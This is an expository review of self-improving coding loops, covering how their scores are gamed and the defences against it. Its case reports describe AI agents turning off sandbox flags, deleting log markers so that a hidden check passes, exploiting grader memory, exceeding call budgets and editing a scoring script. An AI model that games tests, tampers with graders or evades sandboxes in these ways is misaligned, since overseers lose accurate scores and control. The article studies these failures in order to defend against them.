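# Held-out oracles, provenance tracking and sandboxing as defences for self-improving coding loops

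## How a self-improving coding loop works and how its score can be gamed

A self-improving coding loop is a software system that writes code, scores it automatically, and uses the scores to change its own prompts, its own program, or the data that trains its underlying model. Code suits this because a computer can run it and check the result without a human reader. But the loop keeps any change that raises the score, and the score can rise while the system stays the same or gets worse. The three main defences are keeping the evaluation material away from the system, recording where training and test material came from, and isolating the places where code runs and where grading happens.

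### The cycle

Take an invented case. A team owns a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a harness: the code around the model that controls its tools, prompts, memory and search. The team asks the agent for a small sorting library and supplies ten tests. One test feeds in the list 3, 1, 2 and expects 1, 2, 3. The agent's first library passes six of the ten. A round of self-improvement then runs like this:

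1. **Propose.** The agent drafts a change to itself, say a new line in its standing instructions: "try an empty list before you finish".
2. **Run.** The changed agent writes the library afresh.
3. **Score.** A program runs the ten tests and reports eight passes.
4. **Select.** Eight beats six, so the loop keeps the new instructions.
5. **Update.** The changed agent becomes the parent, the version that the next round edits.

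By the end of the round both the library and the agent have changed, and it is easy to credit one with the progress of the other. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey covering 108 methods, separate the two formally. Write $A_t$ for the agent at round $t$. Running it on a task yields a piece of software, a record of the agent's actions, and feedback. An update rule turns the record and the feedback into a candidate agent, which the loop adopts as $A_{t+1}$ or discards. The agent has improved only if its expected gain is positive:

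$$\Delta J_t = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D}\,[\,s(A_{t+1}, q; B) - s(A_t, q; B)\,]$$

Here $q$ is a task drawn from $D$, the range of work the agent should handle, $s$ is the agent's performance on that task, and $B$ is a budget that both versions share. The increase from six passes to eight was measured on a single $q$. Testing whether the agent now writes better code in general requires tasks that played no part in the change.

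Some loops edit the harness and leave the model unchanged. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such loop, AIDE², in which an outer program repeatedly rewrites a research agent's code. The agent sees a public score on each task as it works. The outer program grades the agent on private data and keeps a rewrite only if the grade beats the best so far. In one eight-day run, it accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own source code, is another loop of this kind.

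Other loops train the model's weights. In the sorting case, the model might write the library two hundred times, and the loop would then fine-tune the model on the versions that passed. In self-play, the model also writes the tasks.

Most published loops mainly change the harness. They account for 94 of the 108 methods in Zhou and colleagues' collection, if "harness" covers memory, skills and tools as well as control code, and the other 14 mainly change the weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes harness changes as typically faster and easier to reverse, and weight updates as a slower but more stable way to consolidate gains. Reversibility matters when a loop games its score. A team that finds a bad line in the agent's instructions can delete it, but fine-tuning leaves no such line, and *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin,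 Deng and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody can roll back a weight change precisely.

### Oracles, graders and tests

The *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is right, such as a test suite, a reference program or an answer key. For the sorting library, it is the ten tests with their expected outputs. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, also includes prepared inputs, saved snapshots of earlier output, and the markers that tell a test runner to skip a test. The *grader* is the program that runs the oracle and reports the score. The oracle and grader are often in the same folder, but either can fail while the other works correctly. An error in the answer key or a grader that prints a false total is enough to make the score unreliable.

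The generator, the model or agent whose code the loop scores, may run *visible tests* while it works. *Hidden tests* run only after it has finished. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has 30 programming tasks built around this division. For a database, the visible tests check selecting, joining and grouping one at a time, and the hidden tests combine them in single queries. The hidden tests check only what the written specification requires, so an honest implementation should pass both sets. Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap.

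A *held-out oracle* is an oracle whose contents the generator never sees. Other parts of the system may still receive information from it. In AIDE², the research agent never sees the private data, but the outer loop uses grades computed from that data to plan the next rewrite, so some information about the data flows back.

*Reward hacking*, or gaming, means raising the measured score without achieving what the score should measure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, describes it as exploiting omissions or artifacts in the measure, and stresses that it can happen without a malicious agent. In the notation above, the reported score goes up while $\Delta J_t$ is zero or negative.

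### Four ways to reach ten out of ten

Suppose the sorting agent's score now climbs to ten. At least four histories could lie behind that number without any improvement in the agent.

**Overfitting the visible tests.** None of the ten tests contains a repeated value. The agent writes a function that puts the numbers into a set, which discards duplicates, and then sorts them. All ten tests pass, but a user who sorts 2, 2, 1 gets back 1, 2. A cruder version would store the ten inputs with their answers and sort nothing. Zhao and colleagues found something close to this when an agent that was asked for a compiler produced a 2,900-line hash table of memorised test inputs.

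**Tampering with the grader.** The agent leaves the library unchanged and edits the grader to print ten. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) describe a harness change that is mostly harmless but includes two lines that replace the measured accuracy with 1.0 just before the harness saves it. They point out that an edit can also alter how a version runs, which version wins, what the records state, or what passes to later rounds. For example, the sorting agent could leave every score accurate and change the line that picks the winner.

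An agent can raise its score by obtaining answers instead of working them out. It may find the saved output of an earlier grading run, including the expected answers, in a folder it can read. If it has network access, it may download a published sorting library instead of writing its own code. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports the first kind of leak in a loop that tuned a contract-analysis agent. The agent listed its directory, opened cached result files, and copied out the expected text. It scored 47 out of 47, while the same setup scored 68.1% in a cleaned workspace without tools. Hidden tests of sorting would not catch the second kind of leak if the downloaded library is correct, as it may well be, so a passing score could wrongly suggest that the agent can write a sorting library itself.

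An answer key can contain the same mistake as the code it checks if the same model produced both. Suppose a team gets its expected outputs by running a reference program written by the model that also writes the library. The specification says that names should appear in dictionary order, but both programs sort by character code, which puts capitals before lower-case letters. The library and the answer key therefore both put "Zebra" before "apple", and every test passes even though no one has touched a restricted file.

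Running the code does not expose such an error, because it shows what the program does but not what it should do. Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, trained a small model to misread "at most n" as "below n" and then built answer keys by running the model's own programs. The keys repeated the misreading on all 1,302 tasks that they audited. They concede that this result was nearly guaranteed, because they had planted the error in the model's code. Evidence from ordinary software work supports the same conclusion, though. They cite earlier research in which tests that a language model wrote after the code caught 14% of faults, compared with 25% for independently written tests. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software issues, agents gained nothing from writing their own formal specification and proving their patch against it. Giving them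 a correct specification from outside raised their success rate from 85.0% to as much as 96.2%. Less than half of that gain came from the specification pointing them to the right functions.

### Why a loop makes gaming worse

A biased evaluator gives a wrong score when an agent is run once, but Wahi notes that it also gives a wrong direction when a search uses it as a target. In a self-improving loop, the score decides which agent becomes the parent of later versions. If an honest sorting agent scores eight and another scores ten by gaming the test, the loop selects the second as the parent.

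Each channel's effect grows over successive rounds. With overfitting, every round tries more candidates against the same ten tests, so the chance of a lucky fit grows, and a tip such as "put the values in a set first" stays in the instructions for later tasks. Zhao and colleagues found that longer search did not reliably shrink the difference between visible and hidden scores. A tampered grader does more damage because it gives every descendant ten out of ten, so the scores no longer distinguish between candidates, and even a later change that breaks sorting altogether passes. With leakage, the agent's memory can store the path to the answer file, so the next version opens the file immediately.

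A faulty answer key makes the loop penalise correct behaviour. If the key wrongly listed "Zebra" before "apple", the loop would discard an agent that sorted them correctly. Wahi describes a real case in which a data-loading bug had marked a contract without mandatory tax clauses as compliant, so the agent's correct warning counted as an error. As a result, the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt.

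Loops that train a model's weights pass on gaming through their training data. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) used an environment in which a model can either solve a mathematical puzzle or manipulate the tests. Models learned to manipulate the tests when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples showed it, and the behaviour resurfaced in later reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agents in publicly released runs, using a language model to flag harness edits as tampering. In HyperAgents, a system that rewrites both its task agents and its own improvement procedure, edits flagged in the first ten rounds were still active at the end of runs lasting 80 to 100 rounds, and the final best agents carried an average of 5.2 flagged edits. On edits that the researchers had planted, the model located 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the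 harmless changes. An edit could also count as tampering without raising the score. The figures are therefore good evidence that later agents inherit bad edits, but weaker evidence that those lineages won by gaming the score.

### Three defences

A **held-out oracle** tests the finished work with material that the generator had no access to. For the sorting library, the team would write twenty more tests covering repeated values, capital letters and very long lists, and run them only at the end.

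**Provenance** is a record of where a piece of data or code came from and what anyone did to it. Wang and colleagues test it by checking whether each item is linked to the right producer, version, run and source. An agent's *lineage* is the chain of earlier versions and inputs it descends from. Here the team would log who wrote each test, which copy of the grader produced each score, and whether a published sorting library was in the training data. A log doesn't prevent tampering by itself, but it lets someone find every descendant of a tampered version and throw them out. Without a log, this may be impossible. Wang and colleagues could not reconstruct the ancestry of any agent in ADAS, another self-improving system in their audit, because the released files lacked the necessary links.

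A **sandbox** is a restricted environment that limits which files, processes and networks running code can reach. The sorting agent would get one writable folder and no network, and a clean copy of the grader would run elsewhere. These protections are separate, and *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) treats tampering with the evaluation code and reading the held-out data as different ways to game the score, each with its own defence.

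The table shows what each defence's designers intended it to do, which may differ from its measured effect. Atinafu and Cohen have tested some of the entries for tampering and leakage.

| Channel | Held-out oracle | Provenance tracking | Sandboxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting the visible tests | Main target: a narrow fit should fail on new tests | Shows which tests the loop has already used for selection | Not aimed at this |
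| Tampering with the grader | Little help if the agent can edit the final report | Ties each score to a version of the grader, so that a reviewer can spot changes | Main target: puts the grader out of reach |
| Leakage of answers | Keeps the answers out of the agent's materials | Traces copied solutions and test items in training data | Main target at run time: blocks files and network |
| Answer key with the generator's own mistake | Helps only if the key has an independent author | Shows who or what wrote the key | Not aimed at this |

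The last row is the thinnest. Hiding a wrong key does not correct it, and neither does locking it in a secure room.

### What the evidence can establish

Case reports from working systems prove that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, and they often show the exact steps, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens. Wahi's pass rates, for example, come from single runs on suites of 9 to 100 cases. Mathematical results hold for every system that meets their assumptions, but a team can't use them to determine whether its own loop does.

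To learn what a defence does, researchers have to switch it on and off while keeping everything else the same. Atinafu and Cohen did this with three tasks and two small language models, using both scripted attacks and agents acting without a script. If no attacks succeed in such an experiment, that result covers only the attacks in the script, and Atinafu and Cohen excluded escapes through the operating system. Training experiments can show what a model's weights absorb, which tests of a finished agent cannot, but they are expensive and therefore small. Chauhan and colleagues trained one model of four billion parameters and based their main comparison on four runs. All four runs had results in the same direction, but a one-sided sign test still gives only p = 0.0625.

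Audits examine large numbers of real systems after they have run. Their counts depend on the detector's error rate and on what the developers chose to log, so an audit will miss an agent that copied its answer through an unlogged channel.

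## Case reports from complete self-improving systems

Reports on four systems describe complete loops in operation. The systems differed in which code was editable and which was fixed. Most of the problems began where the generator could change something that the scoring or the safety rules relied on.

### A sandbox switch inside editable code

The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) ran mainly on GPT-4 in 2023, so its failure rates do not describe current models, but its design problem has not aged. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, began with an *improver*, a short program that takes a piece of code, asks a language model for better versions, scores them, and returns the best one. They then ran the improver on its own source code, and ran each result on itself in turn. With $L$ for the language model and $I_t$ for the improver after round $t$:

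$$I_t = I_{t-1}(\hat{u}, I_{t-1}, L), \qquad \hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(u,s)\in D} u(I(u,s,L))$$

Each pair in $D$ contains a task's scoring function $u$ and a starting solution $s$. The improver's score, $\hat{u}$, is the average score of the solutions it produces, so an improver scores well by improving other programs. The model's weights never change.

The rewriting prompts left out the downstream task, and the team tested each improver on problem instances that the loop had not used. On the main task, predicting a noisy rule over ten-bit strings, GPT-4's average score on those instances rose over the first three rounds. One improved improver also beat the original on five other tasks. On 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, it scored 75.1% against the original's 21.2%. Performance fell when the team used two weaker models in place of GPT-4.

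Fresh test instances guard against overfitting but do not stop programs from breaking the rules of the search. In one system, improvers had limits on how often they could call the model and the scoring function. When nothing enforced these limits, most of the early programs stayed within them, but the loop selected programs that exceeded them because they scored higher. The first improver also stated the limits as text, which later rewrites often removed for "simplification". At least one program tried to create a new copy of the model object with a higher limit.

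Zelikman and colleagues then tested whether the models would bypass a sandbox. They added a setting, `use_sandbox=True`, to the line of the improver that scores a candidate. They generated 10,000 rewrites with only the setting and another 10,000 with a comment beside it telling the model not to change the setting. The table shows, with 95% confidence intervals, the share of rewrites that turned the setting off or called Python's `exec` function, which runs code directly.

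| Condition | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 0.42% (0.31–0.57%) | 0.12% (0.07–0.21%) |
| Warning in a comment | 0.46% (0.35–0.61%) | 0.17% (0.11–0.27%) |

The rates were slightly higher with the warning, though neither difference was statistically significant. The figures come from a text search of code that was never run, so they include lines that might never execute and miss subtler ways around the sandbox. Generated comments that discussed the change gave efficiency or something similar as the reason. One rewrite ranked all its candidates outside the sandbox and then checked the best few inside it, so any harmful code would have run before the check.

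At GPT-4's rate of less than half a percent per proposal, 165 independent proposals would have an even chance of including at least one bypass. If the bypass also saved time, selection could favour it, as it favoured the programs that exceeded their budgets. The restriction has to come from outside the program, because the generator could remove a setting inside it by deleting a line of the improver.

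STOP's scoring function also failed without any tampering. It counted the matches between predictions and answers and divided by the number of test items. Some code returned its predictions in an array of a different shape, and the reported accuracy went above 1000%. This probably happened because NumPy, the numerical library, compares a column of 20 values with a row of 20 by checking every value in one against every value in the other. About 200 of those 400 comparisons match by chance, and dividing 200 by 20 gives 1000%. The published scoring code flattens both arrays before comparing them. An accuracy above 100% is easy to notice, but a bug that raised a program's score from 60% to 70% could let it win a round of selection without anyone noticing.

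### Private tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) keep more of the system outside the agent's control. Their coding agent can rewrite its own tools, prompts and workflow, but not the code that stores past agents and selects which to modify next. The underlying language model also stays fixed.

The store is an *archive*. It keeps every new agent that runs and can still edit code, including agents that score worse than their parents. Each round draws parents from the archive at random, with weights

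$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(\alpha_i-\alpha_0)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the agent's benchmark score, $n_i$ is the number of its working children, $\lambda = 10$ and $\alpha_0 = 0.5$. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5. After nine working children its weight is 0.05, about the same as the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves only a fifth of the tasks. The loop therefore keeps returning to weaker and less explored lines. This also limits the harm from gaming, because an agent with an inflated score does not push its honest rivals out of the archive.

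After the loop chooses a parent, a separate model (OpenAI's o1) reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a request for one new feature. The parent implements the feature in its own code, and the resulting child attempts a set of benchmark tasks. After 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real issues from Python projects, had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

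The Polyglot figures come from the full benchmark. On the 50 tasks that guided the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The starting agent scored about the same on both sets, but the final agent scored seven points lower on the full benchmark. Repeated selection on the same 50 tasks would produce this pattern.

Each run's best agent also took the other run's benchmark, which had played no part in its development:

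| Agent | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.2% |
| Best agent from the SWE-bench run | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| Best agent from the Polyglot run | 24.5% | 30.7% |

The SWE-bench agent did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent developed there, which is good evidence of a general improvement. The Polyglot agent's gain on SWE-bench was much smaller. Even on Polyglot, it beat the starting agent by only 1.3 and 1.2 points when the team replaced its underlying model, o3-mini, with each of two Claude models. Much of the improvement from that run may have been specific to o3-mini.

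The agent never saw SWE-bench's private tests while solving a task, but o1, the model that diagnosed its failures, was given the tests and their results along with the agent's log and attempted fix. Information about the tests could therefore pass through o1's feature request into the agent's code, although o1's prompt asked for improvements that were not specific to any one issue or repository. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could have hard-coded solutions this way, and report finding no sign of it when they read the logs and code changes. The transfer to Polyglot is stronger evidence against hard-coding, since memorised answers to SWE-bench tests would not help there, but it does not rule out a small leak that raised only the SWE-bench score.

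Every agent ran in a sandbox with a time limit and restricted network access. The archive recorded each agent's lineage, code changes and scores.

### A hidden check that relied on an editable log

The same team also ran the loop with a different goal, which was to produce an agent that prevented made-up tool calls. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without calling the tool, when its input became very long. In one log it wrote that six tests had passed when it had never run them.

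To detect the false calls, the team had the agent's code write special markers into the log whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. On each of three SWE-bench tasks, an agent could earn up to one point for a log free of imitation and up to one more for using tools in every call to the model. The final score, out of 2.0, was the average over the three tasks.

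Zhang and colleagues hid the checking functions from the agent while it modified itself. They report that gaming was more frequent when they left the functions visible. This supports hiding the functions, but they give no counts, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

The loop ran for 150 rounds. Agent 96 scored 1.67 without gaming the score, after its lineage had tried measures such as deleting imitated calls from the model's text. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the checking functions found no imitation to penalise.

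The hidden functions stayed hidden throughout, but they read a log that the agent's own code produced, and the agent could edit that code. A withheld oracle therefore also needs its input to come from a part of the system that the agent can't alter. Here, a separate program could have run the tools and written the log.

Agent 114 would have ranked first by score alone. The recorded code change shows what it did, but the edit looks like routine tidying, with a comment about using a structured format instead of text markers. The archive made the diagnosis possible, but someone had to read the change and know how the detector works to see why those lines mattered.

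### A grader that accepted kernels without checking them

The AI CUDA Engineer, which the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025, improved by adding to its memory, without changing its own program or a model's weights. It used NVIDIA's CUDA platform to write *kernels*, small programs that run on a graphics processor. It stored successful kernels in a library and used them as examples for later tasks.

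Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) ran their system, The AI CUDA Engineer, on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, a public benchmark. Each task is an operation written in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The system translated the operation into a CUDA kernel, compared the kernel's output with PyTorch's, and then searched for faster versions. The report gives a median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 tasks where the kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch, and speedups of 50 times or more on a few operations.

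Some of the kernels had bypassed the correctness check. In its revised report, the company says that the system had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" and that a Twitter user who tested the kernels helped to uncover the problem. The report describes this as happening in "a small percentage of cases". An earlier company statement, quoted in the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, described it as "a number of cases" and added that the system could also exploit flaws in the benchmark's tasks. The company apologised, promised a revision, and said that it had strengthened the code that checks and times kernels to close many of the loopholes.

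Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes how an exploit of this general kind works. The PyTorch version runs and leaves the correct answer in memory. The kernel then does nothing, and the grader reads PyTorch's answer from the region of memory where it expects the kernel's output. The kernel passes, and it is extremely fast because it has done no work. This is leakage, since the answer reaches the generator's code, but a sandbox that blocked only forbidden files and network connections would not have stopped it.

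The search design could have spread such an exploit. In each round, the models received up to five kernels that had passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest. An empty kernel that passed would have come last, as the best example, and could then have entered the library for use on other tasks.

Before publication, Sakana had tested its top kernels on a range of inputs and looked through them for exploitative code. It also released a dataset of about 30,000 kernels with their error messages and measured speeds, and labelled 17,481 of them correct. Those labels came from the grader, so any errors in the grader carried over into them, but outsiders could rerun the released code.

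Seven months later, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, measured how much flawed tasks could distort the results. They ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. When they excluded the tasks with known flaws, the average fell to 1.49 times. Some kernels had shown false speedups of 50 to 120 times, and a single false 100-fold speedup among 200 tasks raises the average by about 0.5. Gaming by the models can't explain the whole difference, because some KernelBench tasks start from an inefficient PyTorch version, which makes even a legitimate kernel look impressive.

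The team built a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel from several starting states and on several input configurations, and times it in more than one way. They also added language models that screen kernels for errors before the hardware test. The models were right 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error, and raised the share of valid kernels in forward computations from 55–70% to 80–85%.

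Overfitting persisted because the search still optimised speed for a single input configuration. On two simpler operations, the kernels lost performance when the team changed the input size, but the speedup carried over on a more complex block from an image-recognition network. The Stanford lab reports a related difficulty with patching known exploits, as new ones appear and are often harder to detect.

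### A private grade that guides the next rewrite

AIDE², from the company Weco AI, is the most recent of the four systems, and it separates the agent's feedback from the loop's selection score most explicitly. Srikanth and colleagues set it up as two loops, one inside the other:

1. **Attempt.** On task $t$, the inner agent $a$ proposes solutions one after another, $x_i = a(x_{<i}, r^{\text{pub}}_t(x_{<i}))$, using its earlier attempts and their public scores, until it has spent a fixed budget.
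2. **Submit.** The agent chooses one of its solutions, $\hat{x}_t$.
3. **Grade.** A scoring program evaluates the chosen solutions on private data and averages the results over all $T$ tasks:

$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^{\text{priv}}_t(\hat{x}_t)$$

4. **Rewrite.** An outer agent reads the earlier agents and their grades and writes a new version, $a_k = a^{\text{out}}(a_{<k}, g(a_{<k}))$.
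5. **Select.** The agent with the highest $g$ so far becomes the one that the next round edits.

The outer agent can change how the inner agent searches, what it remembers and how it picks its final answer, but not the selection rule in step 5. In the main run, the outer agent was a research agent that Weco's engineers built by hand, and it stayed the same throughout.

The outer agent has access to the private grades and to the files that each evaluation leaves behind, which its reviewing component explores. It therefore had feedback from the withheld material when it produced the seven rewrites, out of 99, that the loop accepted. These raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778, above the hand-built agent's 0.749. In two further runs, the loop accepted two and four rewrites.

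Because the loop kept the highest of many noisy grades, the rise to 0.778 may overstate the improvement. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had no influence on the run. The margins in the table are one standard error, and higher scores are better throughout.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from round 47 | Final agent (round 85) | Hand-built agent |
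|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (algorithm contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

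The final agent clearly outperformed the starting agent on the three benchmarks with many tasks. It also made a large gain on WeatherBench 2, but that result rests on less evidence because the benchmark contributed only one task, with three runs per agent. The final agent clearly beat the hand-built agent on ALE-Bench but had no advantage over it on FML-Bench. The private grade rose between rounds 47 and 85, but only ALE-Bench showed a clear further gain.

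Across the three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a private grade had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so a loop that selected on that score would have preferred them. Some of the rejections were probably due to noise, since several rewrites missed by only 0.004 to 0.007, less than the usual variation between runs.

Reward hacking also declined on a type of task that the loop had not used. The team asked the agents to speed up GPU kernels, then placed those kernels inside the training of real models. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but lost more than half of that speedup in training or crashed there. The rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 39% at round 47 and 32% for the final agent, compared with 39% for the hand-built one. The test covered 38 combinations of kernel and model, so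 the final agent had nine fewer cases than the starting agent. The definition also includes kernels that failed to transfer for reasons other than reward hacking.

Nobody has identified the cause of the fall. One possible cause is an instruction in the final agent's prompts to produce robust solutions because private data will decide the score. Another safeguard, a rule meant to avoid picking lucky high scores, can't be the cause. The team replayed it over the outside benchmark runs and found that it had never changed which solution the agent chose.

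The final agent's code also included a patch for a bug in one task's private scoring script, which made the script crash on every test case if any single case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that AIDE² repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it.

As described, the patch fixed the evaluation itself, so the agent's code could change a private score. An agent with that access could also have made failed cases count as passes. AIDE² kept the private data out of the inner agent's sight but did not fully protect the scoring process from the agent's code.

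The patch also makes grades harder to compare. If it preserved scores that the bug would have erased, an agent with the patch could earn a higher grade than an earlier one without doing better research. The paper does not report how much of the rise from 0.703 to 0.778 came from this. The gains on the outside benchmarks are better evidence because they do not depend on the buggy script. It would be cleaner for the agent to report the bug, a person to fix the script, and the loop to regrade the earlier agents.

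### Comparisons that nobody ran

The four systems differ in all the relevant respects at once:

| System | What it could edit | What the team withheld | What the team recorded | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | Its improver program | The downstream task, from the rewriting prompts; fresh test instances | Generated improvers | No code ran in the sandbox experiment |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Private tests, from the solving agent but not from the diagnosing model; the hallucination checks | Every archived agent's ancestry, code changes and scores | Sandbox with time limits and restricted network |
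| AI CUDA Engineer | Kernels and a library of examples | Little, since the benchmark was public | Kernels, errors and speeds | Did not stop a memory exploit in the grader |
| AIDE² | The inner agent's code | Private data, from the inner agent; the outer agent saw the grades | Successive agents and their grades | Agent code could affect one scoring script |

None of the teams ran the same loop with and without each defence, so a difference in outcome between two rows could be due to any of the columns, or to the models and tasks.

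Zhang and colleagues switched off parts of the Darwin Gödel Machine and found that the SWE-bench score reached only 23.0% without the archive, and 39.0% when the original agent did all the rewriting. Those results show what makes the search effective, but the team ran no equivalent comparison in which the solving agent could read the private tests. Lange and colleagues ran their kernel search with and without the screening models, but they counted valid kernels, not attempts at gaming. STOP's warning, a comment in the code, was the only safeguard against tampering that any team switched on and off and published counts for.

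Cost is part of the reason. One run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, and Srikanth and colleagues describe repeating their own experiment further as prohibitively expensive. A proper comparison would need several runs in each condition, because results can vary by chance from run to run.

The reports also give no rate for undetected gaming. The known cases were discovered through an impossible accuracy, a researcher's inspection of an agent with a perfect score, and an outsider's tests of published kernels. If an exploit produced believable scores and nobody examined the code, these papers would report it as an improvement.

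## Mathematical limits on reusing a withheld test set

AIDE² kept its private data away from the research agent but used the grades to choose between rewrites, and each such choice makes the grades less trustworthy. A score on a finite set of tests is partly luck, so even if nobody reads the tests, a loop that keeps whatever scores highest will keep lucky candidates along with good ones and then build on both.

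### Candidates fixed in advance

In the simplest case, a team draws $n$ hidden tests at random from the work its agent should handle, and scores one finished agent on them. Let $p$ be the agent's pass rate on all such work and $\hat p$ its pass rate on the $n$ tests. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent, bounded quantities, limits how often the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$:

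$$\Pr(|\hat p - p| > \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

If the team scores $k$ agents, the chance that at least one score is off by more than $\varepsilon$ cannot exceed the sum of the $k$ separate chances, $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. Setting that sum equal to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}$$

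With 500 tests and $\delta = 0.05$, a single agent's score is within about 6 points of its true value with 95% probability, since $\ln 40 \approx 3.69$ and $\sqrt{3.69/1000} \approx 0.061$. The margin is 9 points for a hundred agents and 11 for ten thousand. It grows slowly because the number of agents, $k$, is inside a logarithm. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts from the same bound to analyse machine-learning competitions, where entrants repeatedly submit predictions and a public leaderboard shows their scores on withheld answers. The bound holds only if the candidates were chosen independently of the tests.

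### Selection bias

Even with fixed candidates, the winner's score is biased upwards. Suppose 100 agents are equally good and their scores differ only through independent, normally distributed noise. The highest score is then, on average, 2.5 standard deviations above the true value. If each agent's true pass rate is 50%, one standard deviation on 500 tests is 2.2 percentage points, so the top scorer would appear to pass nearly 56%.

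Candidates in a real loop are edits of one parent and take the same tests, so they share some of their luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, allow for this. Let $s$ be the spread in the candidates' true quality and $e$ the spread of the noise that they do not share. On a fresh test set, the best of $K$ candidates overstates its gain by an average of

$$\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}\,\kappa_K$$

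where $\kappa_K$ is the average maximum of $K$ standard normal draws: 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. The bias is largest when the candidates hardly differ, because then only luck separates them.

A rule that accepts any measured improvement adds a further bias. If an edit makes an agent 2 points worse and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, the rule accepts the edit 16% of the time. When it does, the recorded gain averages about 1 point.

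Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, four proposals at a time, and also scored every candidate on 600 separate items. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of proposals improved on the version they would replace. In a pre-registered follow-up, the loop's final score overstated accuracy by 13 to 20 points when it used 16 items to select instructions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. Larger selection sets gave better final instructions on a question-classification task but not on school mathematics problems, so a more accurate score did not always mean a better system.

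*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports a stress test in which overfitting eventually made a question-answering agent worse. The loop changed the agent's memory and its choice of evidence, and used the same 20 examples to propose and to accept changes. Averaged over five runs, the gain on those examples reached 24.4 points. On 100 separate examples, the gain peaked at 5.1 points after the first round, and by the tenth round the agent scored 2.2 points lower than at the start.

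### Why adaptive choice is worse

Hoeffding's inequality requires the tests to be drawn at random, independently of the candidate. In a loop, each candidate depends on earlier scores, which carry information about the tests, so the derivation above no longer applies.

Blum and Hardt describe an attack that shows how bad this can get. The hidden set has $n$ yes-or-no questions, and the attacker knows nothing about the answers:

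1. Submit $k$ lists of random guesses and note the reported scores.
2. Keep the lists that scored at least 50%.
3. Answer each question with the majority vote of the kept lists.

Each kept list beats 50% by luck, typically by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$, so its vote on any one question is slightly more likely than not to be right. Over $k$ votes, the expected lead of right answers over wrong ones grows to about $k/\sqrt n$, while the random variation in the count grows only as $\sqrt k$. The ratio of the two gives an apparent advantage of order $\sqrt{k/n}$.

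With 500 questions, under a normal approximation, the majority vote scores about 60% after 100 random lists and 71% after 500. The 71% score is 21 points too high, because the final list would be right half the time on new questions. If all 501 lists had been fixed in advance, the earlier bound would have limited the error to 10 points.

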